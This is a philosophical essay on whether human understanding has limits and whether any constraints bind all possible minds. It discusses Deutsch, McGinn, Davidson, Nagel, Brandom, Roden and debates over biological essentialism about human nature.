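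### Humans as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks human thought has no permanent limits. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can explain anything that can be explained. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why he expects artificial minds to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans.

Deutsch thinks the human brain is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. If so, its hardware limits human thought only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with the same technology that gives another mind its advantage. Deutsch also considers whether an alien might have special hardware for concepts that humans lack. He says such hardware could only be another computer, connected by signals to the rest of the alien's brain. People could build a device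 that sent the same signals and connect it to themselves.

Chomsky objects that something can be infinite without being limitless. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is Greek. The objection fails against the claim about computing, because a universal computer can run every program. It is stronger against the claim about explanation. Even though a brain could run any program, the program human brains now run might not be able to arrive at every explanation, and Deutsch needs a further argument to show that it could. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also objects that no brain has unlimited memory, which limits the theories a person can entertain.

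Deutsch's claim is also compatible with a great deal of ignorance. Patel cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, meaning they could not total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could learn to, given the right circumstances, because what holds most of them back is culture and interest. Even if he is right, a person can be a universal explainer and never learn to do either.

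### A proof that nobody can survey

A very long proof is a good test of whether running a program amounts to understanding. A proof might have ten billion lines, each of which follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. Anyone who knows the rules could check any single line, but checking them all at one line a second, without sleep, would take one person about 317 years. A hundred thousand people could divide the work and finish in a little over a day. Together they would have established that the theorem is true, but none of them would know why.

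Deutsch allows us to add time and memory, so suppose one woman lives long enough to check every line of the proof and remembers them all perfectly. She still may not know which steps matter, whether the theorem would still hold if its assumptions changed, or how to use the same idea elsewhere. A LessWrong commenter makes a similar point about the Ackermann function, whose values grow extremely fast. With endless time and paper, he could perhaps calculate one of the larger values, but this would have little to do with understanding the result.

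Deutsch replies that if some other mind understands the proof, its understanding is itself the work of a program, which the woman could run too. But whether she would then understand the proof depends on how she runs the program. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language. If the woman executed the other mind's program on paper, she would be in the same position. She would not understand the proof, though perhaps she and her paper together would.

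For the understanding to be hers, the program would have to become part of her own thinking, and the universality of computers guarantees only that she can simulate it. Deutsch's device comes closer to a solution. It is most convincing when it replaces a capacity that other humans have, because the rest of the brain is already organised to use the signals. A human brain might be unable to use the signals of a posthuman capacity until somebody had rebuilt much of it. Another commenter accepts that he could come to understand anything with gradual additions to his brain. He doubts only that his future self could come back and explain it to him.

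Some long proofs may also contain no shorter idea to discover. The theorem would then be true for no simpler reason than the ten billion lines. A posthuman that could take them in at a glance would have the same reason as the woman who checked them one by one. It isn't clear whether the posthuman would understand something she didn't or merely have an easier time.

### Why closure would not be an essence

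Deutsch's argument makes it hard to believe in a limit that would survive every possible change to the brain, though it doesn't show that humans can understand everything with their present brains. McGinn's own account of closure doesn't require such a limit. In the 1989 paper he writes that our descendants will fail to solve the mind-body problem however large their frontal lobes become, "so long as" they form their empirical concepts from perception and introspection. Greater intelligence of the same kind would not help them, but a different way of forming concepts might.

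McGinn can just about conceive of a mind that thinks about brains and experiences in purely abstract terms, much as we think about numbers. If such a mind is possible, the mind-body problem is only relatively closed, as arithmetic is closed to armadillos. But McGinn would not be surprised if the closure were absolute, meaning that no possible mind, including a posthuman one, could solve the problem.

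In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn states that humans are closed "de facto not de jure", in fact but not by necessity. Vlerick and Boudry treat closure as a claim about what is impossible in principle. The two descriptions are compatible. No amount of time, effort or teaching would overcome the limit as long as human brains form concepts as they do now, but brains could have been different and might yet change. Relative closure would therefore belong to human nature only in the weak sense. It could keep everyone now alive from understanding some future mind, but a descendant who lost it could still be human.

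## The argument that all minds must share our basic conditions

The limits that McGinn described depend on how human brains now form concepts. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant have looked for conditions that any brain or machine must meet in order to think or act at all. If such conditions exist and people can work out what they are, people already know something about every mind that technology could produce.

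Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden sets it out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Every agent is subject to certain constraints on thought and action.
2. An agent aware of its own agency can correctly conclude that these constraints bind every agent.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. Humans can correctly conclude that the constraints bind every agent.
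5. Posthumans would be agents.
6. Therefore humans can correctly conclude that the constraints would bind posthumans.

Roden lists 4 as a premise, although it follows from 2 and 3. The fixed nature in this argument belongs to agents in general, not to humans in particular. The argument would still apply to people who lost every trait that distinguishes them from other species, as long as they remained agents. Roden's case against a human essence therefore doesn't count against this argument.

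Suppose one of the constraints is that an agent must be able to give reasons for what it does. A colony of self-repairing robots on the sea floor might have strange bodies and habits, but we would know before meeting them that they could explain their actions. According to unbounded posthumanism, we cannot know this kind of thing in advance and must discover what posthuman agents are like, if necessary by making some.

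Most critics reject premise 1 or premise 2. Those who think that animals can have beliefs without language reject premise 1 in the form that Davidson's work suggests. Roden mainly rejects premise 2, because he thinks that even if all agents have something in common, reflecting on human agency can't tell us what it is. Thomas Nagel didn't discuss this argument, but his objection to Davidson also counts against premise 2, since a creature could know that it was an agent without being able to grasp what agency requires. Hardly anyone questions premise 3. Premise 5 is true by definition for Roden, who allows only agents to disconnect, though he requires very little for something to count as an agent.

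### Languages that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that some people might think in a system of concepts wholly unlike ours. He assumed that any creature with a system of concepts has a language, and that two languages express the same system if each can be translated into the other. On these assumptions, if speakers had wholly alien concepts, we could not translate any significant part of their language.

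Davidson first asked what evidence we could have of a language we could not translate. If some creatures made long sequences of clicks and we found that no interpretation of the clicks worked, we would have little reason left to think they were speech rather than, say, a side effect of digestion. Any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that it was not speech. Davidson believed this, but he admitted that on its own it is little more than a decree that only translatable things are languages, so he looked for further support.

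He appealed to the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present herself as believing exactly that. It seems unlikely that we could attribute such a specific belief to her without translating her words. So if we called the clicks speech, we would credit the creatures with many precise thoughts that we could not identify.

Davidson found more support in the concept of truth. He argued that we cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that a theory of truth for a language must imply, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the French sentence. This bears on alien concepts because someone might credit creatures with a language on the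 grounds that their sentences fit the evidence. A theory that fitted all possible evidence would be true, so an alien language would be one whose sentences were largely true but untranslatable.

The argument from truth is weaker than the argument from evidence. An English speaker who uses Tarski's condition to state in English when a foreign sentence is true has to translate that sentence. It follows that she could not say what would make an untranslatable sentence true, but not that no such sentence could be true.

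The argument from evidence is convincing when translation fails completely. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, yet scholars are confident that it is writing, partly because they can read its numerals and recognise many of its signs from a related script. If they could make nothing of it, it might look like decoration. Davidson considered a harder case, in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they passed on Plutonian warnings of approaching comets, and the warnings kept proving accurate, we would have excellent evidence that Plutonian was a language, but only because some of it had reached us in English.

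A language could therefore be largely closed to us, though we could hardly have evidence of one that was entirely closed. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects to the general principle that no two languages can be mutually untranslatable, though he does not want to defend alien conceptual schemes. He argues that the principle conflicts with any explanation of how people learn languages and how languages develop. For instance, a child's first language of twenty words cannot express most of what her parents say.

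Davidson dealt with partial failures of translation by describing how interpretation works. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch rather than that he has misjudged the mast's position, because this interpretation makes his belief reasonable. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a stranger accepts has to do the same on a larger scale. She can't work out what he means without assuming something about what he believes, so she has to begin by assuming he is right about most things. Philosophers call this policy the principle of charity, and Davidson thought anyone who wants to understand others has to follow it.

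Davidson concluded that no interpreter could ever have grounds for deciding that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike her own. This is a claim about what interpreters can find out. It would establish something about minds only on the large assumption that a mind can't have features no interpreter could ever detect. Davidson also warned against concluding that all speakers share one conceptual scheme because, he wrote, if we can't make sense of the claim that there are several schemes, we can't make sense of the claim that there is only one. His argument does not give defenders of bounded posthumanism a list of concepts that every mind must have.

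### Belief, language and prediction

A future mind might not speak at all. In *Thought and talk*, Davidson (1975) considered creatures without language. It is generally agreed that speaking depends on thinking, since a person who says "The candle is out" must believe that her words are true only if a particular candle is out. Davidson argued that thinking also depends on speaking, though he knew this sounds odd. When a dog chases a squirrel into a wood and barks up the wrong tree, we easily suppose that it believes the squirrel is in that tree.

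His argument, as Roden reconstructs it, runs:

1. To believe something is to hold it true.
2. Holding something true requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and so having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires using it, by attributing true or false beliefs to others about the same things.
4. Attributing beliefs to others requires a language in common with them.
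5. Therefore only creatures with a language have beliefs.

The second step is the most doubtful. The dog is mistaken about the squirrel, but it doesn't follow that the dog understands what a mistake is. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that having the concept of belief can mean several things, and that the argument is unsound on every reading. If it means being able to think about beliefs as such, then small children appear to have beliefs before they have the concept. A child of two can believe that there is juice in the fridge, but most two-year-olds can't predict what someone with a false belief about the juice would do. If it means only being able to correct one's own errors, then perhaps every believer has the concept, but so does a dog that gives up on one tree and sniffs at the next. Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if the meaning changes from one premise to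 another.

Other critics agree. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) finds Davidson's defence of both main premises too compressed to convince. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* defends the common-sense position that animals can have simple thoughts, and judges this argument the weakest of those Davidson inspired against that position. The philosopher Diana Couto suggests that Davidson never meant to deny that animals think, only to show that we could never confirm it. On her reading, the argument limits what we can know about minds without language but leaves open what they can be like.

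Davidson's two arguments are stronger together. If every thinker has a language, and we could translate at least part of every language, then we could partly interpret every thinker, and no mind would be wholly alien. But the first claim is hard to accept for dogs, and there is even less reason to accept it for posthumans, which might resemble us less than dogs do. Davidson also claimed that no one can lose language and still think. If so, the people whom Roden imagines giving up sentences for a medium of shifting images would no longer be thinking. That is hard to believe, because they could still cooperate to build a bridge.

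On Dennett's view, something can have beliefs without having language. We can predict what a frog will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and we can predict a robot finding its way through a maze in the same way. Dennett calls this the "intentional stance". If it works, he sees no further question about whether the frog or the robot really has beliefs. For him, attributing beliefs is a practical skill for dealing with other agents, and it doesn't involve any claim about what is inside them.

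Dennett's view also guarantees that every mind with beliefs is interpretable, because to have beliefs is to be predictable by someone who attributes them. This guarantee is of limited use, because if nobody could predict a posthuman in this way, Dennett would say that it had no beliefs, and we would still have to deal with it. The view also leaves open who has to be able to make the predictions, and perhaps only another posthuman could predict a posthuman.

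### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel attacked the claim that we could conceive of everything that exists. He considered it a form of idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds, and accused Davidson of holding it. As evidence, he cited Davidson's claim that any truth expressible in another language must be expressible in ours. According to the philosopher Alan Thomas, Nagel thought that physicalists make a similar mistake, because they also limit reality to what one favoured description covers.

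Nagel asked his readers to imagine people who permanently have the mental age of nine. They could never grasp many things that other adults can, including much of mathematics. Anyone who told them that nothing exists beyond what they could conceive would be wrong. Nagel then imagined people whose mental powers exceeded his own by as much as his exceeded those of the first group. They might understand truths that he could not, and he saw no reason why humans as we know them should be able to conceive of everything.

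The New York Review of Books review of the book compared our possible position in physics with that of a dog that cannot understand calculus. The nine-year-olds are a better comparison. Because they have a language and can wonder about things, they can say what it would mean for something to exist that they couldn't understand. This answers the suspicion that the idea of such a thing makes no sense.

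Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel's opponents already accept that their view is counterintuitive and think they have strong reasons for it. The example of the nine-year-olds shows only why the view is counterintuitive, just as describing the experience of choosing shows why people believe in free will but doesn't refute those who deny it.

Edward offers another case. A child who can play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests suggest that she will never understand combinations this complicated. Yet she isn't missing a concept, because the explanation mentions only kings, moves and other things she knows about. So even if our concepts could describe everything, superior beings might use them to give explanations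 we couldn't understand. A posthuman's plan might be like this, with every step stated in plain English but the whole too intricate for any unaided human to follow.

Both cases count against premise 2 of the argument for bounded posthumanism. The child who plays chess knows that she acts for reasons, but that doesn't mean she could follow a proof of what every agent must be like. Adult humans might not be able to follow one either. A defender could reply that the constraints on agency are simple enough for anyone to understand with some thought, but the long disputes over Davidson's premises give little reason to expect this.

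However, neither case describes a wholly alien mind. People with a mental age of nine talk to other adults every day and understand much of what they say. Davidson's strongest argument concerns minds we couldn't interpret at all, so he could accept that some of a posthuman's thoughts would be beyond us and still deny that all of them would be.

He could also use Roden's distinction between a mind that someone could interpret and a mind that we could interpret. The nine-year-olds can't follow a university lecture in mathematics, but other mathematicians can. If interpretability in principle requires only that some possible interpreter exists, then Nagel's superior beings are interpretable as long as they understand one another. Roden allows for this when he says that creatures like us could not interpret agents that rewrite their own structure at will, but that something else might. However,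 bounded posthumanism was supposed to show that humans could know something about all future minds, and this reply shows only that future minds could know it about each other.

### Thought as keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that Dennett left out the interpreter. On Dennett's account, the frog has beliefs because people successfully attribute them to it. But attributing a belief is itself a mental act with its own content, so we need to know what gives the people's thoughts their content. If their thoughts have content because someone else interprets them, the same question arises about that interpreter, and so on without end. Brandom concludes that some creatures must have what he calls original intentionality, which means their thoughts are about things without anyone else having to interpret them.

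In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom explains original intentionality by what people do when they talk. An assertion is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. People make some moves in response to their surroundings, as when someone sees a tomato and says it is red. Other moves follow from earlier ones, since anyone who says the tomato is red has to accept that it is coloured. Some moves lead to action, such as picking the tomato. A parrot could learn to say "red" whenever it saw something red, but it wouldn't be claiming anything, because it wouldn't understand that anything followed from what it said.

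Players have to keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom compares to keeping score. Roden illustrates this with someone who sees a figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper and announces that it is Spiderman. The speaker doesn't know that Spiderman is Peter Parker. A listener who does know will count the speaker as committed to the claim that Peter Parker is climbing the building, although the speaker would deny it. Each of them keeps a slightly different score, and for Brandom a claim's meaning consists entirely in its place in these scores.

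If thinking consists in taking part in such a practice, then premise 1 is true, and the constraint is that any posthuman with thoughts of its own would have to belong to a community whose members hold one another responsible for what they say. It could be made of silicon or live in the vacuum of space, but it couldn't be a solitary mind that had never been accountable to anyone.

### What makes a rule the one that people follow

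Brandom's theory depends on norms, since being committed to a claim is a matter of what one ought to accept, not what one happens to do. He thinks norms come from people treating one another's actions as correct or incorrect, rather than existing in nature independently of us. Roden argues that Brandom can't explain how such treatment could create norms, and calls this the norm-grounding problem.

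The difficulty comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We naturally think she has been following the rule for plus, but her answers also fit a rule that Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she is now given 57 and 68, she should answer 125 if she is following plus and 5 if she is following quus. Nothing in her past answers shows which rule she was following, and endlessly many other rules would fit them just as well. A rule therefore can't simply be a regularity in what somebody has done.

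We can't establish that the girl was following the rule for plus by pointing out that she would have answered 125 if asked, because people also make mistakes. If she was tired, she might have been disposed to answer 115, and that wouldn't make 115 the right answer. A description of what she would say doesn't distinguish adding badly from correctly following a different rule.

Brandom accepts these points and uses them against rival theories. His own account begins with creatures that do not yet speak, because language must have developed from something simpler. He imagines a ticket-taker who lets people through a door when they hand over a ticket. The ticket-taker gives the holder the right to enter by treating the ticket as authorising entry. At this stage, treating it that way need only be a reliable habit of opening the door in some cases and blocking it in others.

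Critics including Dennett and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi reply that the ticket-taker's habits are as ambiguous as the girl's sums. They fit the rule that ticket-holders may enter, but also the rule that ticket-holders may enter if they were born within five miles, provided that everyone so far was. They even fit the rule that nobody may enter, if he has been breaking it all evening. We could settle the matter by saying that he judges the ticket-holders to be entitled, but that would give him thoughts with a definite content, which the account was supposed to explain. The philosopher Joseph Heath proposed that norms arise when two individuals expect things of each other, punish departures and settle into a pattern. Expectations also have content, so the same reply applies to his proposal.

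Brandom's defenders could then appeal to an ideal interpreter. A practice would be governed by norms if a perfectly rational observer, who knew everything about the participants' behaviour, would interpret it that way. Roden objects that this doesn't specify what the observer is like. A swarm of robots might exchange radio pulses and sometimes drain the battery of a robot that pulses out of turn. An observer with human habits of interpretation might regard this as punishment for breaking a rule, while an observer with different habits might regard it as a way of saving power. We can't determine which of them is right by calling the observer ideal, because an account of thought was supposed to explain what makes something an interpreter.

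In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden describes the result as a doubling of the subject. The theory explains one kind of mind by its part in a social practice, but assumes a second kind that judges what counts as a practice. Roden argues that we have explained minds in general by pointing to our own local technique for understanding them, without knowing how far that technique extends. He doesn't conclude that we fail to interpret one another, or that interpretation has nothing to do with thought.

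This objection is good but easy to overstate. The puzzle about the girl's sums applies to everyone, so if it showed that no behaviour could settle what a rule requires, nobody would mean anything. Roden needs only the weaker claim that something makes human practices norm-governed and that nobody has said what it is. A defender of Brandom might answer that we can know that a condition is necessary without being able to explain it, as people knew that fires need air long before they knew about oxygen. But people learned this by smothering many fires, whereas humans are the only creatures we know of that give and ask for reasons. With only one example, it is hard to tell what thought requires from what merely accompanies it in us.

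Another possible solution to the puzzle would not help bounded posthumanism. The philosophers C. B. Martin and John Heil suggest that a disposition is a real power that something else can block. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Similarly, the girl could have the power to add even when tiredness prevents her from using it, so her wrong answer would be a mistake about plus rather than a correct answer about something else. If this works, the rule she follows depends on her own powers. A solitary mind could have such powers, so we would lose Brandom's reason for thinking that every thinker must belong to a community.

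Gauker (2026) doubts the value of starting from meaning. He argues that both Davidson and Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom develops, tried to analyse meaning through translation, and that this distracted them from explaining how people communicate. He thinks we need at most an account of what talk about meaning does for us. If he is right, theories of meaning are a poor place to look for conditions on every possible mind.

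### Persons and reasoners without human bodies

Bounded posthumanism can rest on a Kantian idea of the person instead of Brandom's account of norms. The philosopher Daryl Wennemann takes this approach, defining a person as a being that can reflect on itself and its world as a member of a community. *The Concept of the Posthuman* (Wennemann, 2016) distinguishes biological humanity from moral humanity, the class of all persons. A posthuman could leave biological humanity and still belong to moral humanity. Wennemann compares this to flight, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings as birds do, and a computer might likewise be a person without thinking the way a human brain does.

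Wennemann also asks whether we could recognise a posthuman person as a person if it fell outside all our categories of personhood. This is a fair challenge to anyone who speaks confidently about persons beyond our understanding. It has less force against claims about agents that are not persons. Wennemann's own scheme leaves room for such agents, because he allows that technology might produce beings of greater intelligence that lack a moral sense. He explains how to classify posthumans once we know what they are like, but he gives no reason to expect that all of them would be persons.

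Peter Wolfendale, in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, offers a more ambitious defence. He wants to separate reason from the animal in which it happened to develop, but accepts that he must explain how it could have developed naturally. He starts with systems that solve problems without representing them, such as plant roots that branch towards water. Animals with nervous systems combine information from many sources into a single model of their surroundings, and some include themselves in the model and choose between possible actions. But evolution has fitted these models to particular problems. Humans, for instance, are good at judging weight only on Earth.

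On Wolfendale's account, language removes this restriction. Early humans divided their work into steps that they could copy and teach, and they first used words to coordinate those steps. Later, people began to use sentences that described things without belonging to any particular task, and they developed norms about what follows from what. For example, physicists define mass by its exact relations to force and acceleration, so people can use the concept to calculate what will happen on the Moon, where their sense of weight would mislead them. Because nothing limits in advance what a sentence may be relevant to, Wolfendale thinks that reason can in principle deal with anything, and he doesn't see why it should need a human body.

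Wolfendale can partly answer the norm-grounding problem by appealing to tools. A blunt axe is a bad axe whatever anybody thinks of it, so some standards don't depend on an interpreter. The answer is only partial because words are harder to test than axes. Two hunters who had never dealt with more than twenty deer would succeed equally well whether their word for adding meant plus or quus.

Wolfendale's account is more persuasive as a claim about general intelligence than as a claim about agency. A being able to reason about any subject would plausibly need some flexible system for representing things and drawing conclusions, and we could plausibly recognise such a system as something like a language. Roden replies that we have no grounds to assume that every serious intelligence must take part in discourse. Wolfendale describes how one species became able to think about matters far from its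 everyday concerns, but he doesn't show that this is the only way. A machine might, for example, gain the same ability by repeatedly redesigning its own methods without consulting anyone.

### Conditions for talking with us

Bounded posthumanism looks stronger than it is because its argument needs two different senses of "agent". Premise 1 needs a demanding sense, such as a being that can give reasons or hold others to their commitments, because otherwise there would be no interesting constraint that all agents satisfy. Premise 5 is safe only if the sense is much less demanding. Roden's minimal agent is a system that maintains itself, and it has more "functional autonomy" the better it can exploit its surroundings to survive. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a new skill increases it. Such an agent need not talk, belong to a community or have a concept of belief.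 If "agent" has the demanding sense throughout, some posthumans might not be agents, and the conclusion wouldn't apply to them.

A defender might argue that an agent nobody could recognise as an agent is a contradiction. Roden takes this reply seriously, but it changes little. If a technological system kept itself going, competed with us for energy and never did anything we could interpret as acting for a reason, we would have to find another word for it, and it would be no easier to understand.

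Even so, these arguments may describe real conditions for conversation. If a posthuman could hold a conversation with us, we could translate at least part of what it said. It would agree with us about many ordinary things, because otherwise we could never have worked out what its words meant. It would also treat some of its statements as committing it to others, or its promises and arguments would be useless to us. We can know all this in advance, whatever the posthuman is made of. But this knowledge covers only posthumans that could converse with us, and we can't infer from it how many would.

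The argument also leaves open how much of a posthuman would take part in the conversation. Someone who rings an insurance company may understand the clerk perfectly and still learn very little about how the company decides which claims to pay. Similarly, a posthuman could maintain a part that satisfied every condition Davidson or Brandom proposed, while the rest worked in some other way. We would understand the part that spoke to us, but we could trust it as a guide to the rest only if we had other evidence that the two were connected, such as a record of promises made and kept.

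We couldn't interpret posthumans in this way if they couldn't converse, but we might still discover how they worked and predict some of what they did, as biologists do with the arms of an octopus. Judging whether their lives were good would be harder, since we couldn't ask them. But Roden's claim that nobody can evaluate posthumans without making some or becoming one seems too pessimistic for those that could talk with us. We already know that we could ask them what they wanted and hold them to their agreements, which is enough to begin thinking about what we would owe them.

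## Biology and the idea of a human essence

The conditions for conversation would apply to speakers of any species. Roden's argument against radical aliens, however, depends on the claim that humans have no essence, which he supports mainly with evolutionary biology. Most philosophers of biology accept this claim. Devitt (2021) disagrees in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, but he quotes the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's judgement that such a degree of consensus is almost unprecedented in philosophy.

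### Variation as the normal state

Essentialists have always known that members of a species differ from one another. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1980 that they explain these differences wrongly. Aristotle thought that a stone's natural place is the centre of the world, and that it rests anywhere else only because something holds it up. People have often thought, similarly, that each species has a natural form, which every member would reach if nothing interfered. On this view, an albino crow or a two-headed calf is the result of interference. Sober called this the natural state model.

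Biologists now explain variation without the idea of an essence. Cuttings from a single plant may grow tall in a valley and short on a mountainside, and the plant's genes don't make either height the proper one. Natural selection also requires variation, since it can change a population only if the members already differ in heritable ways. The biologist Ernst Mayr called this approach "population thinking" because it treats the spread of differences as a population's normal state and the average member as an abstraction. A British Society for the Philosophy of Science review of Devitt's later book suggests that historians have refuted the usual story that Darwin freed biology from centuries of belief in essences, but the argument about variation doesn't depend on that story.

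In *On Human Nature* (1986), the philosopher David Hull applied the argument to our species. He took human nature to mean an essence, a set of inner traits that all humans and only humans must have. Since species have no such essences, he concluded that there is no human nature. His argument counts against a human cognitive essence but doesn't affect human nature in the weak sense.

For Hull, an organism is human because of its place in the tree of descent. Suppose someone proposes that the capacity for language is essential to being human, and a girl is born with a brain condition that will prevent her from ever understanding a sentence. Her parents are human, vaccines work on her as they do on other children, and any children she has will be human and will probably learn to talk. A zoologist would have no reason to put her in a different species. Choosing another capacity, such as planning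 ahead, wouldn't help the essentialist, since some child could be born without that too.

The essentialist might reply that the girl has the capacity but that damage keeps her from using it. This reply treats speech as her natural state and her condition as interference, which is the model Sober criticised. It also makes the essence a poor guide to what people can understand, because someone could have the capacity all her life and never understand anything through it.

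Descent also explains why the imagined child who could hold a thousand digits in mind would still be human.

### A species as a family

Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin went further and held that a species is a single historical individual. A liver cell and a nerve cell look and behave very differently, but they belong to the same body because of how they developed and are connected. On this view, organisms belong to a species in much the same way, so they need not resemble one another.

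It is unclear how many biologists accept this. Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, calls it the dominant position, at least among biologists, and Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, reports broad support among both biologists and philosophers. Devitt cites a 2017 survey of 193 biologists in the United States and the European Union in which only 2.94 per cent held it. The case against a human essence doesn't depend on whether the view is right. A child can lack the family nose whether we think of the family as one large thing or as a group with many members.

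Many philosophers who define species by descent say that species do have essences, but historical ones. Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, quotes the view that what makes an animal a platypus is "historical or relational". As the philosopher Edit Talpsepp points out, most arguments against essentialism in biology apply only to the idea that all members of a species share an intrinsic nature. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its relations to other things. Being Australian is not intrinsic. In one of Devitt's examples, a racehorse, an opera house and a bottle of wine can all be Australian because each has the right relation to Australia.

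Humans have an essence by Roden's broad definition if they must belong to a certain line of descent. But his argument against radical aliens needs only the narrower claim that the conditions for being human include no capacity or limit of thought. Belonging to a line of descent doesn't seem to require any particular way of thinking, since the same line runs back to single-celled organisms that did not think.

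### Barriers to breeding

Mayr also proposed the best-known account of what separates one species from another, the "biological species concept". It defines a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Horses and donkeys can mate, but their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile, so genes hardly ever pass between the two species. Each species keeps mixing its own genes, which limits how much its members vary and helps keep them distinct.

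The bioethicist Nicolas Agar used this concept to define posthumans. Roden reports that Agar thought posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between enhanced people and everyone else. Like Roden's definition, Agar's has the advantage of not relying on a list of essential human traits. It also gives a fairly clear test, which Roden's doesn't.

Roden objects that the test would fail in the cases that matter most. Mayr's concept doesn't apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually, such as a robot that builds copies of itself. It might also stop working for beings that do reproduce sexually. Breeding barriers keep species distinct because sex is the usual way for genes to spread among animals. If laboratories routinely moved genes between populations that couldn't interbreed, the barriers would matter much less.

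Agar could answer that he meant to classify enhanced humans, not machines. That restriction would be reasonable, but the definition would then exclude artificial minds, which Roden's term "posthuman" was meant to cover. We also couldn't infer from a breeding barrier whether two groups could understand each other. If an enhancement left a couple unable to have children together, they could still talk to each other, and people with very strange new minds might still be able to have children with other humans.

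Roden's alternative relies on DeLanda's flat ontology, which gives the Wide Human the same standing as a biological species. It also gives biological ways of producing order no priority over artificial ones, so a population maintained by factories is as real as one maintained by mating. Both points are plausible. But flat ontology is a claim about everything, and biology supports it only for living things. Gold, for instance, seems to have an essence, since anything with atomic number 79 is gold and nothing else is. Roden can accept this without weakening his argument, provided that humans are more like a family than a chemical element.

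### Devitt's hidden natures

Devitt thinks that species are more like gold than this suggests. He first defended the view in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008) and later gave it a whole book. He accepts that descent is part of what makes an animal a tiger. The other part, he argues, is something inside the animal, probably for the most part genetic. His argument has three steps:

1. An animal has stripes because it is a tiger.
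2. The direct cause of a tiger's stripes is something inside it, acting together with its environment.
3. So what makes an animal a tiger must include this inner cause.

Devitt wants to know what produces the stripes in each tiger now, and a tiger's ancestors can't be doing that. He separates this question from the question of how tigers came to have stripes, which calls for an evolutionary history.

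He also thinks his opponents misuse Mayr. The biological species concept defines what makes a group a species rather than a genus or a subspecies, but not what makes an animal a member of a particular group. Similarly, a law may define what makes an organisation a trade union without settling who belongs to the miners' union. This is a good reply to anyone who infers directly from Mayr's concept that membership depends on breeding, but it doesn't establish that membership depends on anything inside the animal.

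Devitt cites as evidence that biologists reclassify animals when they discover genetic differences. They once put all African elephants in one species. In 2001, researchers found a deep genetic division between forest and savannah elephants and concluded that they were two species. This fits Devitt's view and the rival view equally well, since we would also expect a deep genetic division between populations that had long been separate.

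The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith asked why the inner cause of a trait should be essential to the species. Devitt abandoned his original answer and now replies that an animal is striped because it is a zebra, so whatever makes it a zebra must cause the stripes. This inference is doubtful. Several kings of Spain had a jutting jaw because they were Habsburgs, but descent made them Habsburgs, not the genes that shaped their jaws. Similarly, "because it is a zebra" might only mean that the animal inherited its stripes from other zebras.

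Even if Devitt is right, his theory doesn't provide a cognitive essence. He writes that "probably, no phenotypic feature is essential". A phenotypic feature is any trait of an organism's body or behaviour that results from its genes and surroundings. For example, the same inner nature gives Himalayan rabbits white bodies with black ears and noses if they grow up in moderate temperatures, but turns them black all over in the cold. A human brain might likewise develop different powers in surroundings nobody has tried, so a limit that appears in all present conditions need not belong to the essence.

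Devitt's view allows one way for human understanding to have a necessary limit. Suppose that the essential part of the human genome prevented brains from growing a certain circuit in every possible environment, and that only a brain with this circuit could follow some alien thought. Anyone whose parents had edited that part of the genome to remove the obstacle would not be human, so no human could grow the circuit. But nobody has found such a link, and Devitt leaves it to biologists to discover what the essence contains. The essentialist would also have to show that an implant could not replace the missing circuit.

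### Oderberg's rational animals

Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, defends a more traditional kind of essence. He thinks we should classify an organism by its structure and characteristic functions rather than its ancestry. Physicists believe that hydrogen first appeared about three minutes after the universe began, but nobody defines it by its origin, and Oderberg sees no reason to treat living things differently. Biologists answer that hydrogen atoms are alike wherever they come from, whereas animals resemble one another largely because they inherit their traits from common ancestors.

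Oderberg holds that a human is, by structure and function, a rational animal, as Aristotle taught. He takes this definition more literally than most people do. John Locke imagined a parrot that could reason and called it a person but not a man, whereas Oderberg calls it a human being that looks like a parrot. Oderberg also imagines Glog, which has a clay body, twelve tentacles and three heads full of liquid hydrogen, and speaks in microwave pulses. Glog is rational because it can form concepts, draw conclusions and plan its life, and it is an animal because it feeds, senses and reproduces. Oderberg therefore concludes that Glog is human in every way that matters.

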